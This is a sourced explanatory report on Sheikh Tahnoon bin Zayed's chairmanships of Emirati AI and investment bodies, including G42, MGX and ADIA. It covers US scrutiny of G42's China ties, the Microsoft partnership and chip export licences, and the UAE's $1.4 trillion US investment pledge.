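# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and the concentration of AI power in the United Arab Emirates

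## Tahnoon's offices and what each one controls

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, born in 1968, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the country's richest emirate, and a brother of the UAE's president. He also runs a large part of the country's AI effort. He chairs G42, the main Emirati AI company; MGX, an investment firm with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic; the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which invests the emirate's oil savings; and the government council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. In most countries, different people would hold these jobs, and some of them would oversee the others.

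The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi has most of the land and nearly all the oil, and its ruler has served as federal president since the country formed in 1971. The country has no political parties, and the federal assembly only advises. The Al Nahyan family rules Abu Dhabi, and its head, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, has been president since 2022.

Tahnoon and the president are two of the six sons of Sheikha Fatima bint Mubarak and Sheikh Zayed, the country's founder. Tahnoon started in business, founding First Gulf Bank in 1992. He became deputy national security adviser in 2013 and succeeded his brother Hazza as national security adviser in February 2016. In March 2023 the president made Tahnoon and Hazza deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi. On the same day he passed over his brothers, including Tahnoon, and named his own son, Sheikh Khaled, crown prince.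 Tahnoon was still national security adviser and deputy ruler on 21 October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). He and Fialkow, an American venture capital founder, discussed "opportunities for collaboration". Tahnoon regularly holds such meetings, which is unusual for a security adviser.

### The bodies he chairs

| Body | Chairman since | Who owns it | Size |
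|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | By 2023 | Private company; Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft hold stakes | No public valuation |
| MGX | March 2024 | Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners | $49 billion in its first fund |
| ADIA | March 2023 | Government of Abu Dhabi | About $1 trillion |
| AI council | January 2024 | Government body | Not a fund |
| International Holding Company (IHC) | By 2021 | Listed; Royal Group has the majority | Market value of roughly $240 billion in 2025 |
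| First Abu Dhabi Bank | 2017 | Listed | The UAE's largest lender |
| Royal Group | By 2021 | Private family conglomerate | Unpublished |

G42, founded in 2018, sells cloud computing, data-centre capacity and AI systems to governments and companies. Its subsidiary Core42 handles the cloud business. Mubadala, a state fund that Tahnoon does not chair, bought a stake in G42 in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake also holds one, according to SWF Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*. Microsoft is also a minority shareholder.

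Tahnoon chaired a meeting of G42's board in November 2025. The Abu Dhabi Media Office listed the others present: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; Egon Durban of Silver Lake; G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao; its general counsel, Martin Edelman; Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak; and Jassem Al Zaabi, a senior Abu Dhabi finance official. Through Smith and Durban, two American shareholders can see how the company is run, which mattered a good deal once US officials began asking about G42's links to China.

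Tahnoon makes policy through the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The president created it by law in January 2024 and named Tahnoon chairman and Crown Prince Khaled vice chairman. According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, its job is "developing and implementing policies and strategies" on AI research, infrastructure and investment in Abu Dhabi. The council also draws up financing plans, picks investment priorities and can start investment projects itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Xiao have had seats on the council from the start, and all three also serve alongside Tahnoon at G42 and MGX.

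ADIA is a sovereign wealth fund, which means the state owns it and uses it to invest surplus money, in this case from oil. It invests in shares, bonds, property and private companies around the world, and AI is one of many areas it puts money into. IHC is a conglomerate with interests from property to mining, and AI is a small part of its business. Its parent is Royal Group, the private holding company that Tahnoon runs.

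He became chairman of First Abu Dhabi Bank in 2017, when First Gulf Bank merged with a state-backed rival to form it. His chairmanships of the bank and Royal Group are well attested up to 2021 and probable since then, as the two appear less often in recent lists of his posts than the AI bodies do.

### The loss of ADQ

Tahnoon no longer controls ADQ, though many profiles still say he does. ADQ is a state holding company whose assets include Etihad Airways, the country's nuclear power company and the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. He was still chairing its board on 19 December 2025 (ADQ, 2025). Six weeks later the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, the body above Abu Dhabi's main state funds, put ADQ under a newer fund called L'imad. Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution* (2026) gives the purpose as creating "a sovereign investment powerhouse".

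Crown Prince Khaled chairs L'imad, and EnterpriseAM noted that Tahnoon is not among its named directors. ADQ had $263 billion in assets, and the combined fund has around $300 billion, according to Global Finance's *Sheikh Khaled bin Mohammed bin Zayed*.

Tahnoon lost state assets when the merger put ADQ under his nephew, but the chief executive who had built the fund, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, moved to a company Tahnoon controls. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reported that Alsuwaidi left the day before the merger to run Lunate, an asset manager with about $115 billion under management and investments in OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lunate is a unit of Chimera Investment, which Tahnoon controls, according to The Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate*. Lunate already combined state money with Tahnoon's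 private interests, because ADQ and Chimera had been its two anchor investors.

### What "$1.5 trillion" means

Press accounts commonly put the wealth under Tahnoon at $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which roughly matches the public figures for the institutions. ADIA's $1 trillion and ADQ's $263 billion add up to nearly $1.3 trillion, and IHC's market value brings the total to about $1.5 trillion. ADQ should no longer be counted, but ADIA, IHC and MGX's new fund still add up to about $1.3 trillion.

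These sums combine figures that aren't comparable. The largest by far, ADIA's $1 trillion, is government money, and it is an outside estimate because ADIA does not publish its total. IHC's figure is the market value of the whole company, including shares that other people own. MGX's fund includes clients' money.

The chairman of a state fund can influence strategy, senior appointments and large deals, but he cannot sell the fund, borrow against it for himself or leave it to his children. Mubadala is the clearest example because it has published its legal form. Its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* describes the fund as a company created by a 2017 law, with the Abu Dhabi government as sole shareholder and supervisor. ADIA's money also belongs to the government. ADQ shows the difference between chairing and owning better than any statute, because a one-page resolution removed its $263 billion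 from Tahnoon's control, which would not happen to an owner. His position at Royal Group and Chimera is closer to ordinary private control, but those bodies publish the least.

### Who owns MGX

Who controls MGX is hard to establish. American politicians disagree about it, and some have described the firm inconsistently. In June 2026, *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, described MGX as "owned and controlled" by Tahnoon. The report is mainly about his stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Its footnote on MGX cites a Bloomberg company profile and two news stories, but no ownership filing. In a separate request for a hearing, Democrats on the committee called the firm "UAE state-backed".

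MGX's founding documents support describing it as "state-backed". The AI council announced MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as "foundational partners", according to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. The government's account, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*, describes MGX as "a partnership between Mubadala and G42". The Edge Malaysia cited unnamed people familiar with the plan who expected new capital from Abu Dhabi's government to fund the first deals. Aletihad (2026) reported that Mubadala put more money into MGX in 2025. The partisan magazine The New American quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that calls MGX "co-owned by G42".

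None of these gives ownership percentages. Mubadala's share of MGX is state property. G42's share belongs to G42's shareholders, and how much of G42 Tahnoon personally owns is not public, so he may own part of MGX indirectly. Given his chairmanship and his standing in the ruling family, it is fair to say that he controls MGX, but the evidence does not show that he owns it.

### MGX's money and its stakes

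In June 2026 MGX finished raising nearly $50 billion for a single fund. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that the backers were regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions, and called it the first time the emirate had relied on outside investors in this way. The fund formally closed on 1 July at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target, and had by then invested in 14 companies (Quartz, 2026). *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Gulf sovereign funds are outside MGX but still part of the region's politics. Foreign pension funds, however, expect reports and returns, and their investment gives people beyond the family a claim on how MGX behaves.

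MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and it has joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia in a $30 billion investment vehicle for data centres. It co-led an Anthropic funding round in February 2026 and wants to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

Tahnoon chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year on 19 October 2026. The directors discussed MGX's investments in SpaceX, in a $65 billion Anthropic round that valued the company at $965 billion, and in a $5 billion round for the data company Databricks, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

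Those are the sizes of the whole rounds, and MGX's own investments were smaller. A minority stake in Anthropic or OpenAI brings a share of the profits and a relationship with the people in charge, but it does not let anyone in Abu Dhabi direct either company. MGX now has such relationships with rival American labs.

### How the posts connect

Tahnoon's offices work together on data centres. In January 2024 the AI council gained the power to set priorities for AI infrastructure. By March it had announced MGX, and "AI infrastructure (including data centers and connectivity)" came first among the new firm's three areas of investment. Khazna, a large data-centre operator that G42 had developed with Mubadala, was the obvious local candidate for investment.

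In 2025 the telecoms group e& agreed to sell its 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42, the majority shareholder. MGX and Silver Lake then became minority shareholders, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

Tahnoon chaired the council that wrote the policy, the firm that invested and the company on the other side of the deal. Silver Lake was already a shareholder in G42. ADIA had no announced part in the deal, but Tahnoon also chairs that fund, which is about twenty times the size of MGX's and could provide capital if a project outgrows MGX.

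There is a sensible case for this arrangement. A data centre needs land, power, chips, customers and a lot of long-term capital at about the same time, and a country where one person can arrange all of these will build faster than one where five agencies have to agree. The arrangement is weaker at pricing deals and rejecting bad ones. When MGX buys a stake in a G42 company, someone has to ask whether the price is right for MGX, and the people best placed to ask are directors who sit on both boards.

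### Who can overrule him

The president appointed Tahnoon to the AI council and can replace him. In February 2025, according to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), he issued a new membership list for the council. *UAE President issues AI Council resolution* records that Tahnoon stayed as chairman and Khaled as vice chairman, and that the additions included Alsuwaidi, then still at ADQ, and Sultan Al Jaber, the head of the state oil company.

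The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs also oversees the state funds ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad, along with the oil company, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. Tahnoon has a say as a member, but evidently not enough to have kept control of ADQ.

Tahnoon's main potential rival is Crown Prince Khaled, though "rival" may be the wrong word for a nephew who is also his deputy on the AI council. L'imad's plans include "advanced industries and technologies", which overlaps with MGX's territory. When G42 signed preliminary AI agreements in Athens in October 2026, Khaled was the royal in the company's photograph (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*). This suggests that G42 is a national project with more than one patron, though Khaled may simply have been travelling on state business.

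Other brothers also hold senior posts. Abdullah is foreign minister, Hazza is the other deputy ruler, and Mansour became chairman of Mubadala in the same month that Tahnoon took over ADIA. Mubadala has $385 billion and was buying stakes in chipmakers long before MGX existed. Its chief executive, Al Mubarak, is vice chairman of MGX and also sits on the boards of G42 and L'imad, according to Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice*. He probably serves partly as Tahnoon's colleague and partly as an observer in Tahnoon's companies for the rest of the family.

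The main counterweight to Tahnoon in research is the Advanced Technology Research Council, a separate state body whose institute builds the Falcon family of language models. Tahnoon does not chair it, but its secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, sits on the AI council, which Tahnoon chairs.

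## Winning Washington's trust: G42, China and the June 2024 visit

G42 needed American chips to become a serious AI company. Large AI models need thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones. Washington already barred their sale to China. In August 2023 it extended its controls to some Middle Eastern countries, and from that October exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the region, as Freifeld reported in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. American officials feared that China would get the chips through the UAE, or use them remotely in Emirati data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, handles the licences, so Tahnoon's AI plans depended on whether American officials trusted G42, which he chaired.

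### Why US officials distrusted G42

Much of the case against G42 became public in November 2023, when Mazzetti and Wong (2023) reported in the New York Times investigation *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* that the CIA and other agencies had warned about the company's work with Chinese firms. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Tahnoon at the White House that June, and US officials had mentioned sanctions. The account of these talks came from a dozen people, most unnamed. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said at a conference that week that he hadn't finished reading the story.

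G42's use of Huawei equipment is well documented. Unnamed officials told the Times that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, had helped build G42's computing systems. A G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, then said on the record that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". The more serious allegations come only from unnamed officials, who feared that G42 could pass American technology, or the genetic data of millions of Americans, to China, but did not say it had done so.

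G42 also had documented business ties to China. The Wire China found two G42 subsidiaries in Chinese corporate records, both run by a former executive of Yitu, an AI firm that Washington had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42's $10 billion investment fund, 42X, had a Shanghai office and a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. During the pandemic, G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company. The Commerce Department blacklisted several BGI units in March 2023.

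Peng Xiao's career added to the suspicion. He was born in China, studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati citizen. In 2015 he became head of Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance firm. DarkMatter had hired former American intelligence officers to develop a system later used to spy on the government's opponents, according to a Reuters investigation that The Wire China cites. Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017 to develop public-safety technology. Corporate records and company announcements support Xiao's role and the Huawei agreement, but they do not show that he took part in any hacking. The CIA compiled a classified profile of him, according to unnamed officials, but its conclusions are unknown.

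The evidence on ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, is more mixed. In December 2019 US officials citing a classified assessment told the Times that the Emirati government used the app to track users' conversations and movements. DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019) reported that Apple and Google had removed it. ToTok's executives acknowledged using technology from Yeecall, a Chinese firm. The claims that the app was built for spying and that a company run by Xiao stored its data both come from US intelligence. Company representatives denied that ToTok was a spy tool. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said the app's encryption did not stop G42 from reading users' conversations, which is evidence that G42 could read them but not that it did.

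In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42 and 13 affiliates. He accused G42 of working extensively with China's military and intelligence services. His letter cited documents the committee had reviewed, but its footnotes also cite press reports, including the Times investigation, so it is only partly independent evidence. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 "categorically denied" ties to the Chinese government and called its Chinese partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies".

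### How G42 changed

Alan Estevez, then the U.S. Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, recalled telling Tahnoon, "You're going to have to make a choice." He gave this account on the record to the Times for a 2025 investigation, which World Trade Scanner republished as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*.

Most of what is known about the next year comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E.*, published in July 2026. The fullest retelling is Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*. When Tahnoon came to Washington in June 2023, US officials gave him a list of conditions, including an independent audit of G42, and he accepted them. The public record of that trip is much thinner. The White House's *Joint Statement Following the Meeting Between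 National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* and Tahnoon (2023) includes the phrase "trusted technology ecosystems" but does not mention G42.

Estevez later went back to Abu Dhabi to check. He toured G42's headquarters, met Tahnoon's chief of staff and came away satisfied, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* Others in the administration were not, and the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. (Outlook India puts the inspection after the CIA's work. Nasha Niva puts it before, which fits better with the stated reason for involving the agency.)

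CIA director William Burns chose Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer who held a senior job at headquarters. Gannon went to Abu Dhabi in 2023 as station chief, under cover of an embassy post. For more than six months he gathered intelligence on G42 while telling Tahnoon what the company had to do to get American technology. When he learned something that contradicted Xiao's promises, he mentioned it informally to Xiao or to Emirati officials, and the problem soon went away. G42 removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment.

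This was a quick way to get problems fixed, but it was a poor audit, because each hint also revealed to G42 something about what American intelligence could see, and a problem that disappeared might have been solved or better hidden. Gannon retired from the CIA in summer 2025 and now works in private intelligence. He also belongs to the US-UAE Business Council, according to the Middle East Institute. He therefore has an interest today in good relations between the two countries, though there is no evidence that this affected his judgement at the time.

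G42 made its choice public in December 2023, when Xiao told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). By February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese holdings, including the ByteDance stake. Gallagher, who a month earlier had wanted G42 considered for the blacklist, said he was glad to see it cut its exposure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

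In April, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese technology. Each company had to give security assurances to its own government, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in Britain if G42 broke the agreement, according to AGSI's *AI, Advanced Technology the Focus of Tahnoun Visit*. Chip shipments still needed Commerce Department approval.

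That June, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra said working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was generally a positive development, as quoted in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). In effect, the US government was relying on a private shareholder to help police G42. Microsoft had good access for this, but its $1.5 billion investment also gave it a stake in the relationship going well.

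### The June 2024 visit

Tahnoon flew to Washington in early June 2024 on one of the royal family's Boeing 787s, with Gannon aboard, according to the Journal. The UAE Embassy's *UAE National Security Advisor H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon Visits Washington* (2024) lists meetings with Sullivan, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, senior State, Treasury and Defense officials, and Senators Chris Coons and Mark Warner. Biden is not on the list. Tahnoon also saw former president Barack Obama, then went to Seattle to meet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder, Bill Gates.

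He travelled as national security adviser, and the embassy's statement gave his companions government titles too. It lists Peng Xiao as a member of the AI council; Alsuwaidi, who then ran ADQ, as minister of investment; and Mubadala's Al Mubarak as head of a government agency. It does not mention G42, although the company's chairman and chief executive were both there and its dealings with Microsoft were high on the Seattle agenda.

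The delegation raised export controls, according to a source who spoke to Al-Monitor (2024). BIS had slowed chip exports to the region, which frustrated some of the affected companies. A senior BIS official had visited the Gulf in May, when the Emiratis agreed to improve their own export controls. Tahnoon chaired funds that wanted to buy American technology assets, so he also wanted clarity on the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

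The official readouts are vaguer, and none of them announced any chips. According to the embassy, the two governments were working on a "common policy and regulatory framework" to protect data and intellectual property, and Tahnoon called for a ceasefire in Gaza. The Emirati account of his meeting with Sullivan, carried in Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE and US discuss regional and global issues* (2024), covers strategic relations and regional stability but does not mention AI. AGSI noted that the State Department's readout of his meeting with Deputy Secretary Kurt Campbell was almost entirely about AI.

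The Journal also described a private gathering at Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, near the CIA's headquarters. Xiao gave American officials a presentation on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that few people in Washington then took seriously. He argued that without G42's cooperation, such companies could soon threaten America's lead. The officials began arguing with each other while the Emiratis watched. Xiao was right about DeepSeek, which shocked Silicon Valley seven months later. But that doesn't establish that the US should have sold chips to G42, and his argument clearly served G42's interests.

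### What the Biden administration allowed

The licences and rules show that two seemingly conflicting accounts of the outcome describe the same policy. The Times reported that all the UAE could get from Biden was a Microsoft deal that gave G42 a small number of powerful chips, with limits on their use. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*, summarising the Journal's reporting, says the administration created a framework that let the UAE receive advanced chips "under strict conditions".

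In September 2024 the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, visited Washington. The two sides reached "important understandings" on AI, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Call with His Highness President* (2024). At the end of that month BIS began allowing foreign data centres that passed a rigorous security review to become "Validated End Users". Their suppliers could then ship chips under a general authorisation instead of seeking a licence for each sale. The rule gave the UAE a way to apply but did not itself approve any applicant.

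The chips came through Microsoft. In December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cited two unnamed sources who said the US government had approved exports to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The licence barred people from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, from accessing the chips or the site, according to GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*.

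Microsoft later confirmed that licences from the Biden years had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. The actual number of chips was smaller, because some were newer H100s and H200s, each of which counts as more than one A100. Biden therefore allowed top chips into the country, since the H200 was among the best Nvidia sold in 2024, but he kept the numbers low and the chips in American hands. In November 2025 Brad Smith still described direct access to the most advanced chips as "part of G42's future", according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*.

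A week before leaving office, the Biden administration proposed applying its limits on chip quantities more widely. Its January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with no limit, countries of concern with no access, and a middle group with a cap on chip imports. Senate Banking Democrats noted that the UAE was in the middle group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and later approved far larger numbers of chips.

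The visit probably helped Tahnoon, but it is hard to say how much. The Microsoft deal came before it and the licences came after. The remaining terms left G42 dependent on an American company.

### The doubts that remained

G42 divested its China fund by transferring it to Lunate, another firm under Tahnoon's control. Bloomberg reported the transfer in July 2024, a month after the Washington visit. Senate Banking Democrats cite that report as a sign that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. The transfer addressed Washington's most pressing concern by separating the Chinese investments from the company that would be using American chips, but it left those investments under Tahnoon's control.

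A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached the Chinese military through Huawei. China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Unnamed sources said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew how China would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Senate Banking Democrats describe it as "U.S. technology", a stronger claim than Middle East Eye's, which describes the technology as Emirati.

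If the intelligence was right, it explains why some officials resisted the chip sales so strongly. But it concerns events before G42 made its promises, so it is not evidence that the company broke them. Middle East Eye's article includes no reply from G42, though a company spokesman had told the Times a month earlier that G42 was "grounded in integrity" and committed to audits and safeguards. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary in the Trump administration, told Congress that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties to China, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

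### Both sides of the promise

Tahnoon's double role made the bargain much easier to strike. In most countries, an American official with the same complaint would have had to persuade a government, which would then have had to persuade a company and its shareholders, but Estevez could put the choice to Tahnoon alone. As chairman, Tahnoon could have G42 remove its Huawei equipment and change suppliers, and as national security adviser he could promise that the state would protect American technology.

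The same arrangement weakened the promise, because the Microsoft agreement required G42 to give security assurances to the UAE government, whose national security adviser was G42's chairman. If G42 had broken its promise, the Emirati official best placed to find out and tell Washington would have been reporting on a company he chaired. The Americans had little reason to rely on Emirati oversight of G42, and they used their own: a CIA officer in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's president on the board, and licences that kept the chips under Microsoft's control.

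## The March 2025 meetings, the $1.4 trillion pledge and access to chips

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, G42 still relied on Microsoft for access to top American chips. The Biden administration's last export rule capped chip exports to the UAE, and companies were due to start complying in May. Tahnoon flew to Washington in March. Sixteen months later, G42 could buy advanced chips without a licence, and the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

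### The Washington visit

Trump received Tahnoon in the Oval Office on Tuesday 18 March. A dinner with Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet members followed, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). The Circuit's *Trump gives UAE’s Sheikh Tahnoon warm White House welcome* reports that Tahnoon came with Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala, Sultan Al Jaber of the state oil company and Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador. Tahnoon praised Trump's economic policies for attracting foreign investment, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed meets Donald Trump, discusses strategic partnership prospects* (2025) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

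Several of the officials he met that week had power over the chip exports or US investments he wanted. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington* (2025) lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export licences, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the committee that screens foreign investment. It also lists National Security Adviser Michael Waltz, CIA Director John Ratcliffe and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto.

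Tahnoon also met or spoke with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Larry Fink of BlackRock, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Alex Karp of Palantir, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan Engages with U.S. Tech Leaders*. G42's Peng Xiao joined him for the talks with Nadella and Musk. Three of Tahnoon's other bodies, MGX, ADQ (which he still chaired at the time) and Core42, announced deals. ADIA, the biggest fund he chairs, had no part in those deals.

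Abu Dhabi's government signed a contract with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud system to run its public services. WAM presented the deal as one of the results of the visit, though it had little to do with investment in the United States. The government, in which Tahnoon is deputy ruler, was buying from Microsoft and a subsidiary of G42, which he chairs.

The two governments' statements do not mention chip exports, but the Business Council lists the "export of AI and advanced technologies" as a subject of Tahnoon's talks with the executives. Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, argued that the UAE's plans depended on getting American chips, and thought Tahnoon was probably seeking a special AI arrangement with Lutnick and Bessent. The UAE got roughly that two months later.

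G42 had one quick success when the foreign investment committee cleared the company's $335 million investment in Cerebras, an American chipmaker, soon after Tahnoon met Bessent. The timing suggests that the visit helped, though the committee had been reviewing the investment since the previous September.

### What the UAE pledged

On 21 March the White House announced that the UAE had committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework" covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. It named five deals:

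| Deal | Emirati party | Announced size | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, a data-centre and energy fund | MGX | Up to $100 billion, including partners' money | The fund already existed; Nvidia and xAI joined it |
| Energy and data-centre venture with Energy Capital Partners | ADQ | $25 billion, in a 50:50 venture | Announced two days earlier |
| Critical minerals partnership with Orion | ADQ | $1.2 billion | Not fully new |
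| Stake in a Texas gas export plant | XRG, the state oil company's foreign arm | Not given | Public since 2024 |
| Aluminium smelter | Emirates Global Aluminium | $4 billion, a figure given in May | Yes, though long planned |

Holland and Maccioni reported in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (Reuters, the same day) that the smelter appeared to be the only fully new deal. The company's spokesperson said even the smelter had been one of its ambitions "for several years". The four deals with a published size add up to about $130 billion, less than a tenth of the pledge, and most of that is the amount the MGX partnership aims to raise from all its investors. The White House did not explain where the rest would come from.

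Nothing in the announcement looks binding. It contains no yearly schedule, no list of who will pay what, and no penalty for falling short. WAM's statement three days later described the deals but left out the $1.4 trillion, although Emirati officials have repeated the figure many times since. The pledge runs to 2035, six years after Trump's presidency ends.

Al Mubarak took over much of the follow-up. He returned to Washington in April to advance the plans Tahnoon had raised, according to WAM's *Khaldoon Al Mubarak meets with key officials in Washington* (2025). In May the two governments put him and Lutnick in charge of a wider economic framework. Tahnoon had opened the negotiation, but the pledge also drew on institutions other than his own.

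### Is $1.4 trillion plausible?

The pledge would require the UAE to send the United States $140 billion a year for a decade, about a quarter of its annual economic output of somewhat more than $500 billion. ADIA could not cover the total even if it sold everything it owns, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. ADIA and Mubadala together have just under $1.4 trillion, but much of that is presumably in the United States already.

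The official figures for past investment are hard to reconcile. The UAE had $35 billion of direct investment in the United States in 2023, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). By that measure, the UAE would have to invest four times its existing total every year to meet its pledge. But Emirati officials say the country has already invested $1 trillion.

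Both numbers could be right. Direct investment means a lasting stake in a business, usually 10% or more, and leaves out most of the ordinary shares and bonds that sovereign funds hold. The $1 trillion figure presumably includes those holdings. American officials have since confused the two measures. The July 2026 export rule calls the UAE a source of "foreign direct investment" worth "over $1 trillion", nearly thirty times the White House figure from the year before.

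Whether the UAE can meet the pledge depends largely on what counts toward it. If the UAE has to add $1.4 trillion in net new capital, as the Emirati commercial attaché implied by calling the sum "additional" in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment*, the pledge is close to impossible. It becomes much easier if the UAE can count its partners' money, borrowed money, imports, and American assets bought with the proceeds from selling other American assets. The business council, which promotes trade between the two countries, counts "purchases from the United States" as part of the framework.

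### What the UAE had invested by late 2026

In June 2026, Al Mubarak and Lutnick reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). In October, Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he did not disclose the targets or show how the projects in his letter added up to that total, according to EconoTimes (2026).

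The best public tally is the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026), which counted more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" in the year after Trump's May 2025 visit. Its highlights include about $65 billion of Boeing orders by Emirates, Etihad and Flydubai, as well as Microsoft's spending in the UAE, which is not Emirati investment in the United States. Publicly traceable Emirati investment in the United States was therefore probably well below $140 billion in the first year, though the funds may have bought a lot of shares and property without announcing it.

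Another hint is that Emirati officials were still highlighting $1 trillion in American investments at a New York forum in November 2026, according to *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had given the same figure in March 2025. It is a round number and perhaps nobody has updated it, but hundreds of billions in new money should have raised it.

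The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has also made the pledge harder to keep. Otaiba acknowledged that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had strained the economy. He had promised in March that the framework would "stay on track" (Combs, 2026, *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge*).

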